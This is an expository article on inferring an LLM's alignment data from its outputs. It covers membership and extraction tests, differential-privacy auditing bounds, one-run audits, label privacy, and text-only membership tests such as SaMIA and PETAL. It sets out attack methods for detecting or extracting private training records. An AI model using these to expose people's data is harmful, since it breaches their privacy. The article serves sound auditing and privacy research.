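# What black-box text outputs can reveal about the data used to align a model

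## Alignment data and what an outsider can observe

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to pick a token. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions, following instructions, or refusing dangerous requests. To improve its performance on these tasks, developers train it further on alignment data, which consists of smaller, selected collections of example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, problems with checkable solutions, and written statements of how the model should act.

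In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) use "alignment data" to mean any targeted collection of data that steers a model's behaviour or builds a particular skill, such as mathematics. They prefer the term to "post-training data" because developers increasingly include such data in earlier training stages too. This broad definition suits an outsider, who usually cannot tell at which stage a record was added.

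Developers seldom publish alignment data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, call it the most important and least transparent part of the recipe. They note that on 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had released its post-training data. Their Tülu 3 models are an exception, with public data, code and weights, and much of what researchers know about alignment data comes from such open models. For most other models, outsiders have the generated text and what they can infer from it.

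### How each kind of data enters the model

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer to imitate, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" followed by four good sentences. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Every pass over the demonstration trains the model towards the same wording. Tülu 3 used about 939,000 prompts at this stage, 100,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Later sets are larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million demonstrations in the data for Olmo 3, another fully open model, including 302,406 from WildChat.

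A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred. If the prompt is "My landlord kept my deposit, what can I do?", the preferred response might ask which country the user lives in, while the rejected one confidently cites the wrong country's law. The judgment can come from a person or a model. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected four responses to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one.

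There are two common ways to train on such pairs. The older one first trains a reward model, a separate network, to score preferred responses higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to write responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The labels therefore affect the language model only through the reward model's scores, and PPO never trains it to reproduce the labelled responses. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main intuition for why PPO should leak less about individual pairs.

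Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the reward model. The problem that PPO tackles, high reward with a penalty for drift, has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by an exponential function of the reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that any trained model implies a reward for each response, given by how much more likely that response has become since the start, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When one compares two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss that training can minimise directly on the pairs:

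$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, usually the model produced by SFT. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and each pair contributes a loss of 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the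 probability of the preferred response while halving that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight in each update.

Only the ratios appear in this formula, so training on a pair can change the model merely by raising the probability of the preferred response from one in a trillion trillion to two. Nobody who samples from the model will ever see that response. Someone who can read the probabilities can measure the change exactly, but someone who reads only text can detect it only if it also affects the text in some other way.

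In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert and colleagues introduced, each training example is a prompt paired with a program that checks the answer. A typical prompt might be "Pens cost $2 for three. What do twelve pens cost?", with a checker that compares the last number in the response with 8. Other checkers test whether the response follows a formal instruction, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The model writes its own answers and receives a fixed reward for each correct one and nothing for the rest, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Tülu 3's RLVR stage also used PPO, with the checker in place of the reward model, and had just under 30,000 prompts.

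RLVR has no fixed wording for a model to memorise, and some prompts may leave hardly any trace. In GRPO, a popular variant, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training signal is how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* that this signal is zero if every answer is right or every answer is wrong, even though the prompt was in the data.

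Written principles state how the model should behave, for example, "Tell users what you cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere." Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a document of such principles, released for anyone to use. In the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says that it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude also uses it to generate training data: relevant conversations, responses in line with the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. Principles therefore reach the model partly as demonstrations and preferences, which a company may leave unpublished even when it publishes the principles.

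### Four questions about one dataset

Suppose a company tunes a health assistant on 50,000 preference pairs. Each record contains a patient's question, two draft answers and the choice made by one of forty nurses. An outsider could try to learn four things about this dataset.

Membership inference tests whether a particular record is in the training data. The tester already has the record, perhaps because she wrote the question herself. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced this test to machine learning and explained that a positive result alone can do harm, because a patient whose record was used to train a model for some disease probably has that disease. With alignment data, the tester must also decide what counts as a record. Feng and colleagues distinguish testing for the prompt with a single response from testing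 for the whole preference pair. For RLVR, the tester can test only for the prompt.

In attribute inference, the tester knows part of a record and guesses the rest. For example, she might use a patient's question to guess his age, or a nurse's choices to guess the nurse's speciality. A correct guess does not show that the dataset leaked anything. Shokri and colleagues observe that if a model has learned a real correlation, such as one between a visible trait and a disease, the guess works equally well for people whose data the developer never had.

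Property inference tries to learn facts about the dataset as a whole, such as what share of the questions were in Spanish or whether most of the nurses worked in one country. It can succeed even when no individual is identifiable, and the information it can reveal is often the developer's secret rather than a patient's.

In extraction, the tester starts without a candidate text and prompts the model until it outputs one of the patients' questions, word for word or nearly so. How close the match must be is a matter of judgement. Barbero and colleagues show an arithmetic question from the open model OLMo 2 that has the same problem and answer as a training record but different wrong options. Their measure of similarity in meaning gave this match 0.986 out of 1, while a letter-by-letter comparison gave 0.699. A tester without the dataset may also get a convincing patient's question and be unable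 to tell whether a patient ever wrote it. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe membership tests as the foundation of stronger extraction attacks. They add that tests used this way must very rarely identify text as training data when it isn't.

### Why a good average can hide a useless test

A membership test gives each record a score, and the tester labels every record above some threshold a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test labels as members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes the test over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

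The AUC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Carlini and colleagues evaluated a simple test that calls an image a member if an image classifier's error on it is low. On an even mix of members and non-members, the test was right 60% of the time. When the threshold was set so that it mislabeled only one non-member in a thousand, it found no members. Among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The paper also describes the reverse case, an attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC would be barely above 0.5, even though the attack would be a serious matter for the people it identified.

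A recent experiment on a language model found the same gap. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with new documents inserted. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They then compared the new model's probabilities with those of the original run, whose training data was otherwise identical. For documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, meaning that a member outscores a non-member about three times in four. But at an FPR of 1%, with one threshold for all sources, the test caught only 3.8% of members.

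If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, a test with those rates would flag about 4 members and 99 non-members, so roughly 96% of the flagged documents would be false positives. If half of the 10,000 were members, the same test would flag 190 correctly and 50 wrongly. An outsider rarely knows what share of the documents are members.

A test with a higher AUC isn't guaranteed to perform better at a low false-positive rate (FPR). For one of the RLVR-trained models in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the test had an AUC of only 0.713, yet it caught 7.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. That is nearly twice the share that the OLMo 2 test caught, at a tenth of the FPR. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but someone choosing by AUC would have picked the OLMo 2 test. Researchers also use the true-positive rate at a low FPR to check claims of differential privacy, a mathematical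 limit on how much one record can influence a model.

Both tests had advantages they would lose in a realistic setting. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.15 million demonstrations, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. They then tested how well 13 published methods could distinguish records used in training from held-out records from the same sources. The best method averaged an AUC of 0.558, and most of the methods used the model's token probabilities.

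### Levels of access

How much a tester can find out depends heavily on what she can see. Four levels cover most cases.

| Access | What the tester gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Generated responses to prompts of her choice | Repeated sampling, and comparison of wording and behaviour |
| Logits | Scores for the possible next tokens as well | The probability of any given response, even one the model would never produce unprompted |
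| Weights | The model itself | All of the above, plus internal activations, further training and full control of the prompt format |
| Data and records | Datasets, training logs, staff to interview | Looking the record up |

Logits let a tester compute the probability of a given response in one pass through the model. Without them, the tester can in principle estimate it by sampling many times and counting how often the response appears, but a long response can require too many samples. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each correct token a generous 90% probability, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The tester would need more than a billion samples to expect to see it once.

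A tester also benefits from a reference model. A text may be likely under a model because developers trained on it or simply because it is easy to predict, and a version from before the training in question helps to tell these apart. Banaei and colleagues asked how many matched pairs of documents a tester needs to detect training on a whole collection with 80% reliability. The tester needed 13 pairs with the original run as the reference (which no real tester would have), 14 with a reference retrained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the final stage. The developer of a closed model can withhold all of these reference models.

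The names for these levels of access are used inconsistently. Shokri and colleagues called their attack "black-box", although their tester received the full list of probabilities for each query. Many later papers also use "black-box" for access to logits, while others call that level "grey-box". "Black-box" can also mean access to text only, which some authors make explicit with "label-only" or "strict black-box". Liu and colleagues call their setting "white-box" although their auditor reads token logits and does not use gradients. Their "grey-box" auditor has the same access to the model but lacks labelled examples from the same source as the training prompts. A claim that a black-box test works is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the tester could read.

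People want to know what data was used to align a model for different reasons. Some want to know whether their own words were included. ShareGPT users had posted their conversations without agreeing to their use in training. Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT conversations, but Lambert and colleagues later left the dataset out of Tülu 3 because of the lack of consent. Authors worry about copyright, and the makers of tests and private prompt sets want to know whether a model was trained on them. Rivals have a commercial interest in alignment data, which Barbero and colleagues treat as a competitive asset. They argue that a company that trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model may be training in part on the original data. Regulators and auditors need to check what developers say about their training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the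 kinds of access a company could give them, from logits and weights to summaries of training data and interviews with staff. How much access auditors should get is disputed. The paper reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

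## How an attack's success becomes a lower bound on leakage

Suppose one membership test catches 12% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and another catches 60% at a false positive rate of 40%. Both beat guessing, but it isn't obvious which indicates more leakage. Researchers compare such results on the scale of differential privacy, which limits one record's influence. This limit applies to every possible test, so if any test does well, the limit cannot be very strict. Using an attack this way is called privacy auditing.

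### From a guess about one record to a value of ε

Suppose the company trains the health assistant many times with one patient's question in the training data and many times without that record. The models within each group still differ because training involves random choices, such as the order of the records. A tester receives one model and has to decide which group it came from. In statistical terms, she tests the hypothesis that the model was trained without the record, and she rejects it if the evidence against it is strong enough. Her FPR is now the share of models trained without the record that she labels wrongly, and her TPR is the share of models trained with it that she labels correctly.

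Differential privacy limits how far apart these two rates can be. Write $M(D)$ for the model that a training procedure $M$ produces from a dataset $D$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and for every set $S$ of possible models. If ε and δ are both zero, no record has any effect. If ε is 1, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 8, about 3,000 times. The δ leaves room for rare outcomes that break this limit. Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Epsilon*, recommend a δ far below one divided by the number of records, which for 50,000 records means far below 0.00002.

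The inequality holds for every set $S$, so it holds for the set of models that the tester would label as trained with the record. Let $D$ contain the record and $D'$ lack it. The probability on the left is then the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

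This is why *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes differential privacy as a worst-case bound on membership inference. Swapping the datasets and applying the same argument to the answer "not a member" gives $\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}}$, which is more useful when a test misses very few members. An auditor reports the larger of the two lower bounds.

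If δ is small enough to ignore, the test that catches 12% of members at an FPR of 1% implies an ε of at least ln 12, or about 2.5. The test that catches 60% of members at an FPR of 40% implies an ε of at least only ln 1.5, or about 0.4. It finds five times as many members, but a positive result from it is much weaker evidence of membership.

Published rates usually come from a different experiment, with one model and many records. The RLVR test in the previous section caught 7.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, but this doesn't establish a bound of ln 73, about 4.3. Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure, and the probabilities in its definition come from the randomness of training. Negoescu and colleagues define a separate measure for a single finished model, in which the randomness comes from picking a record. Their measure needs no retraining, but they note that a statistically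 valid bound on the procedure requires retraining, or at least resampling the training set.

### Confidence limits

An auditor can only estimate the true rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose the company trains 100 models with the record and 100 without it, and the tester flags 12 of the first group and none of the second. Her estimated FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. But a test with a true FPR of 3% would produce no false positives in 100 trials about 5% of the time.

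Auditors therefore replace each estimated rate with a pessimistic limit, usually by the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The upper limit on the FPR is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. The lower limit on the TPR is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. Each limit can fail 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. With 12 true positives and 0 false positives, each out of 100, the TPR limit is 6.4% and the FPR limit is 3.6%, and the infinite estimate becomes a lower bound of 0.56.

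More models help. If the company trains 1,000 of each kind and the tester flags 120 and 10, the point estimate is still ln 12, about 2.5. The lower limit on the TPR is now 10.05% and the upper limit on the FPR is 1.83%. The certified bound is

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{0.1005}{0.0183} \approx 1.70.$$

The 95% confidence level applies to the audit method rather than to this particular bound. If the whole audit were repeated many times, at most one bound in twenty would exceed the true ε.

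The number of trials also limits how high the lower bound can go. A tester who labelled all 2,000 models correctly would certify a lower bound of only 5.6, even if the procedure copied every record into the weights. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives the same figure as the maximum for 1,000 trials.

All this assumes that the tester fixed her threshold before she saw the results. Many auditors instead try every threshold and report the highest bound. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the resulting error on simulated audits where they knew the true value. In one setting, bounds with a nominal error rate of 5% exceeded the true value more often as the sample grew: in 1.8% of audits with 100 trials per side, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

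They then recomputed the bounds of several well-known audits with valid methods. Where auditors had picked the best threshold afterwards, the bounds fell by 5% to 93%. The largest drop, from an average bound of 0.54 to 0.04, came in an audit of a procedure with a proven ε of 1. Part of this fall occurred because the valid methods are conservative, and in the simulations they erred far less often than the permitted 5%.

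One remedy is to choose the threshold on some of the trials and compute the bound on the rest. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest a version of this as the default, rotating through five parts of the data. Another remedy is to list the candidate thresholds in advance and require a higher confidence level for each. With 20 candidates, the error probability allowed for each limit shrinks from 2.5% to 0.125%, and the bound in the example drops from 1.7 to about 1.3.

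### Auditing in one training run

Aligning a large language model 2,000 times to test one record is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a way to test many records in a single run. The auditor picks, for example, 100 records, flips a fair coin for each, and includes a record in the training data only if its coin lands heads. After training, the auditor scores all 100 records and uses the scores to guess how each coin landed.

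Differential privacy limits how good these guesses can be. Before training, the odds on each coin are even. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities: that of getting this model with the record in, and that of getting it with the record out. If δ is zero, the ratio cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the chance of a correct guess is at most

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

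An ε of 1 limits the chance of a correct guess to 73%, and an ε of zero limits it to 50%. This limit, $p$, holds for each coin even if the auditor already knows how all the earlier coins fell, so it applies even though the records share a training run and may influence one another. Steinke and colleagues build up the total one coin at a time and prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be high than the number of heads from a biased coin that lands heads with probability $p$, which follows a binomial distribution.

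To certify a lower bound on ε, the auditor finds the largest ε for which a score at least this good would have at most a 5% chance. Suppose 75 of 100 guesses are right. Using 0.75 as the probability $p$ of a correct guess gives a naive estimate of ln 3, about 1.1. But if $p$ were 0.668, 75 or more guesses would be right about 5% of the time. That $p$ corresponds to an ε of 0.70, which is the lower bound the auditor can certify.

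| Guesses | Correct | Naive estimate of ε | Certified at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 20 | infinite | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | infinite | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | infinite | 5.8 |

Even a perfect score on 100 records certifies an ε of only about 3.5. Auditors like to abstain because, if the test is reliable for only a few records, guessing those alone can certify more than guessing all 100, as the row with 20 guesses shows. The auditor must fix the number of guesses beforehand, for the same reason as with thresholds. When Dorseuil and colleagues corrected one-run audits that had chosen the number afterwards, the average bound for a procedure with a proven ε of 1 fell from 0.55 to 0.36.

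A positive δ adds a little to the 5%. In the proof, the addition is at most $2m\delta$, where $m$ is the number of coin flips, and it is usually much smaller. For 100 records and a δ of 0.00001, the addition is at most 0.2 percentage points.

Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training. DP-SGD limits how much each record can contribute to an update, then adds random noise to the total. The proven upper bound on ε was 4, and a single training run gave a lower bound of 1.8, but their auditor could see the model's weights throughout training.

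The argument depends on the coin flips, which ensure that only training can connect the model to the included records. If an outsider instead compares records that a developer chose with records that the developer did not choose, the two groups may differ in topic, date or style, and a test can succeed by picking up that difference. An outsider can flip the coins only for records she supplies.

### Using the whole curve

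So far each audit has used a single pair of rates. Each threshold gives its own pair, and plotting all the pairs gives a curve. A more general version of differential privacy, called f-DP, limits the whole curve. For every FPR, a function $f$ gives the minimum share of members that any test must miss. Under perfect privacy, a test must miss at least 90% of members at an FPR of 10%, and at least 80% at an FPR of 20%. The lower $f$ is, the more the procedure may leak. An ordinary $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee corresponds to a particular $f$ whose curve is made of straight segments.

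Auditors often assume a smoother shape, known as Gaussian differential privacy. Its single parameter μ has a concrete meaning. Telling the two groups of models apart is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A pair of rates then fixes the whole curve:

$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{TPR}),$$

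where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding position on the standard bell curve. For the limits of 1.83% and 10.05% from the earlier example, μ is at least 0.81. Converting the Gaussian curve back at a δ of 0.00001 gives an ε of about 3.4, twice the 1.7 that the same counts certified directly.

The higher number is trustworthy only if the curve really is Gaussian. Dorseuil and colleagues prefer this method for DP-SGD, whose curve is close to Gaussian. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, class it among heuristics that can inflate a bound and sometimes sacrifice formal correctness. Their caution applies to the worked example, where a TPR of 10.05% at an FPR of 1.83% could come from a procedure with a true ε of 1.71 and a δ of zero, in which case a certificate of 3.4 would be false. Ordinary alignment training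 adds no calibrated Gaussian noise, so an auditor has little reason to assume a Gaussian curve there.

The curve can also improve one-run audits. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) notes that the original method gave tight results only when δ was zero, and uses f-DP to improve on it. In the comparison by Dorseuil and colleagues, which corrected the selection problem, the proven ε was 8. The original method certified an ε of at least 3.1, and an f-DP version certified at least 4.4. Both auditors could see inside the training process.

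### How much data an audit needs

*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* reports that audits that retrain the model usually need thousands of runs or more. Negoescu and colleagues report thousands for Clopper-Pearson limits and about 500 for Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty in a different way. Certifying an FPR of 0.1% takes 3,687 trials without a false positive, so 1,000 such trials are not enough. For Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the probability ratio rather than its worst value, *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) derives confidence intervals that hold for finite samples and guarantees that are optimal in the worst case.

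An attacker also needs to know what ordinary records look like, to tell a training record from one that is merely easy to predict. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) studied how many reference records from the same population this takes for a very simple learner, which releases the noisy average of $n$ records drawn from a bell-curve population with many features. An attacker can need on the order of $n + n^2\rho^2$ reference records to compete with one who knows the population perfectly, where $\rho$ measures the noise relative to the population's spread. For 10,000 training records and a $\rho$ of 0.1, that is about a million, a hundred times as many as the learner used. An attacker who already knows how the features vary together needs only about a hundred reference records.

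Existing attacks use roughly as many reference records as there are training records, and only to set a threshold. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that current audits may underestimate leakage. Their theorem concerns averages rather than language models, so it gives no figure for an alignment dataset. But it shows that an attack can fail because the attacker knew too little about the population.

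### Why the bound holds for a tester who sees only text

A tester who reads generated text never sees the model $M(D)$ in the definition, but her bound is still valid because the text is computed from the model's weights. Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, which means that no calculation on the output of a private procedure can make it less private unless the calculation uses the data again.

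Generated text depends on the weights, the tester's prompts and the random numbers used to pick tokens. Once the prompts and random numbers are fixed, each possible set of weights produces one text. The weights whose text makes the tester answer "member" form a set $S$, and the inequality holds for that set. Because it holds for every choice of random numbers, it also holds on average over them. The tester's TPR and FPR therefore satisfy the same inequality, with the same ε, as those of someone who inspects the weights directly. If the tester's rates satisfy it only if ε is at least 1.7, then the training procedure has an ε of at least 1.7.

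The condition about not looking at the data again matters for deployed products. If a chatbot's output filter blocks any answer that matches a training record, the data affects the text through the filter as well as the weights, so the audit measures the leakage of the whole service.

A low bound does not show that leakage is low, because text can reveal far less than the weights contain, and the bound can fall far short of the true ε. Suppose every model trained without a record gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and every model trained with it does so 2% of the time. A tester who samples once and says "member" if the answer appears has a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 1%, for a bound of 0.7 before confidence limits. If she samples 1,000 times and says "member" when the answer appears at least 15 times, her rates are about 90% and 8%, and the bound rises to about 2.4.

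In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) audited finished image classifiers without access to the training process. With 5,000 randomised images, the simple attack certified an average lower bound of 0.21. A better attack, which predicts how hard each image should be for a model that hasn't seen it, raised this to 0.25. Their auditor could still read the model's scores, which a text-only tester cannot see.

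Hiding the scores does not always prevent leakage, however. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack on HAMP, a defence that scrambles a classifier's confidence scores but does not change its chosen label. The attacker submitted 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image and recorded only whether the label was right. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 28.5% of the members among deliberately mislabelled images, which gives a point estimate of about 5.7. The figure is weak evidence of how much chatbots leak, because a label is a much simpler output than a paragraph and mislabelled images are unusually easy to detect.

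### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A lower bound of 0.2 means that ε is at least 0.2, so the true value could be 0.3 or 30. A better attack, more samples or fuller access to the model could raise the bound. Failed attacks, however many, do not establish an upper bound.

Modi and colleagues added a step to DP-SGD that periodically discards the most unusual training examples, and proved that this leaves the guaranteed upper bound unchanged. In two of their setups, standard audits gave lower bounds near zero at almost every privacy level tested, while the proven upper bounds ran from 2 to 10. They write that either the true ε is smaller than theory predicts or the audits miss some leakage. Auditors plant test records that are unusual by design, so the new step tends to discard them. When the researchers let an attacker plant 1,100 crafted updates directly into training, the lower bound rose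 from 4.43 without the step to 27.26 with it. These two bounds cover the whole group of planted updates and can't be compared with bounds for a single record, but they show that the near-zero results depended on the attack.

Upper bounds come from proofs about the training procedure. A proven ε limits every attacker, regardless of knowledge or computing power. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, give 1 to 10 as the typical range in practice. Under their interpretation of ε = 8 for DP-SGD, an attacker choosing among at least 18 equally likely people has at most a 50% chance of identifying the one in the data. Training without differential privacy provides no such guarantee, so an outsider who certifies a lower bound of 0.2 for an ordinary chatbot has no upper bound to compare it with.

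A lower bound can also refute a claimed proof of privacy. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the open-source code of a training method that seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30. Their lower bound on leakage exceeded the claimed upper bound, so they concluded with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not provide the claimed guarantee. Such errors are common. Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, although they inspected the programs' internal state, which is far easier than testing a complicated system through its outputs.

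When an implementation is correct and the auditor has enough access, the audit's lower bound can come close to the proven upper bound. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes audits that achieve this for DP-SGD. A large gap may mean that the proof is loose or the attack is weak, and the auditor cannot tell which from the audit alone. A later section covers bounds measured on fine-tuned language models.

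### When only the label is secret

The definition so far protects a whole record, which may be more than is necessary for preference data. The prompts might come from a public collection and the responses from a public model, so that the only private fact in each record is which response a nurse preferred. Label privacy, or label differential privacy, protects just that fact. It uses the same inequality, but $D$ and $D'$ now contain the same prompts and responses and differ only in one label, such as whether the nurse preferred response A or response B.

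Label privacy is a much narrower guarantee. A model could recite every prompt and both responses word for word and still have perfect label privacy, as long as it gave no hint of which response was preferred. A membership test that detects the prompts is therefore no evidence against a claim of label privacy.

The one-run method also works for preference labels, because the proof by Steinke and colleagues requires only that each secret be a fair coin flip. The auditor takes 100 preference pairs, flips a coin to decide which response to mark as preferred in each, and tries to recover the flips from the trained model. If 75 guesses are right, the certified ε for the labels is again 0.70. In a set of 50,000 pairs, the coin flips mislabel about 50, or 0.1%.

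With real labels, a correct guess is much weaker evidence of leakage. If nurses choose the more cautious answer 90% of the time, anyone who knows this can guess 90% of the labels correctly without querying the model. Differential privacy limits how much seeing the model can improve on that, because it can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With an ε of 1, odds of 9 to 1 can grow to about 24 to 1, or from 90% to 96%. An accuracy of 90% therefore shows nothing about leakage unless the auditor also reports the starting odds.

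A lower bound on label leakage also gives a lower bound on leakage for whole records. Changing a label amounts to removing one record and adding another. If a procedure protects records at ε with δ = 0, each of those steps can multiply the probability of an output by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the procedure protects labels at 2ε or better. A certified label leakage of 0.70 therefore means the record-level ε is at least 0.35.

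## Membership tests that use only generated text

Membership tests without probabilities began with classifiers that output only a label. A classifier tends to fit its training examples closely, so a slight change to a training image rarely changes the label, while the same change to an unfamiliar image does so more often. A label-only attack alters the input in many ways, or by increasing amounts, and measures how much it can alter the image without changing the label. The more it can, the more likely the image was in the training data. The attack on HAMP in the previous section relied on the same effect.

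In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this idea on Pythia-6.9B, an open model pretrained on a public corpus called The Pile. They gave the model the first part of a text, both unchanged and altered, and compared the continuations with the real one. If the text was in the training data, the alterations should have made the continuation only slightly worse. Swapping neighbouring words, substituting new words, and translating the text into another language and back gave AUCs of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

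One reason they give is that pretraining shows a model each text only once or a few times, so the model is barely more stable on those texts than on others. The other is that changing a word is a coarse intervention, because it can alter the next word the model generates whether or not the text is a member. The tests did better on computer code, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.78, but a test that used the model's probabilities reached 0.88 on the same code.

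### Estimating probabilities from sampled text

Later text-only tests, like most probability-based tests, are based on the idea that a model gives its training text a higher probability than other text. The tester cannot see this probability, so she estimates it from the text the model generates.

SaMIA, which Kaneko and colleagues published in 2025, tests membership using long continuations. The tester gives the model the first half of a text and samples several continuations. She scores each one by ROUGE-N, the share of the real ending's N-word sequences that also appear in the continuation, and averages the scores. If the real ending is "at nine on weekdays" and the model writes "at eight on weekdays", three of the four single words match, but only one of the three two-word sequences does. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

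Long continuations soon drift away from the original text. Suppose a record reads "The clinic opened in 2019 after a long delay", and the model continues "The clinic opened" with "its doors to". The rest of its output then doesn't show whether it could predict the real ending, even if it would have produced "after a long delay" when given "The clinic opened in 2019". Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, name two weaknesses of such methods, this drift and the use of exact matching, which gives no credit for a word that is nearly right.

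PETAL, a method from He and colleagues, uses only the first token of each response. The tester gives the model the first token of the real text, then the first two, and so on to the end. Each time, she records the token the model generates next and measures how close it is in meaning to the real one. An embedding model turns each token into a list of numbers, with similar lists for tokens with similar meanings. She then compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the tokens are largely unrelated. If the real text is "We all love" and the model follows "We all" with "like", then "love" was probably a likely choice too.

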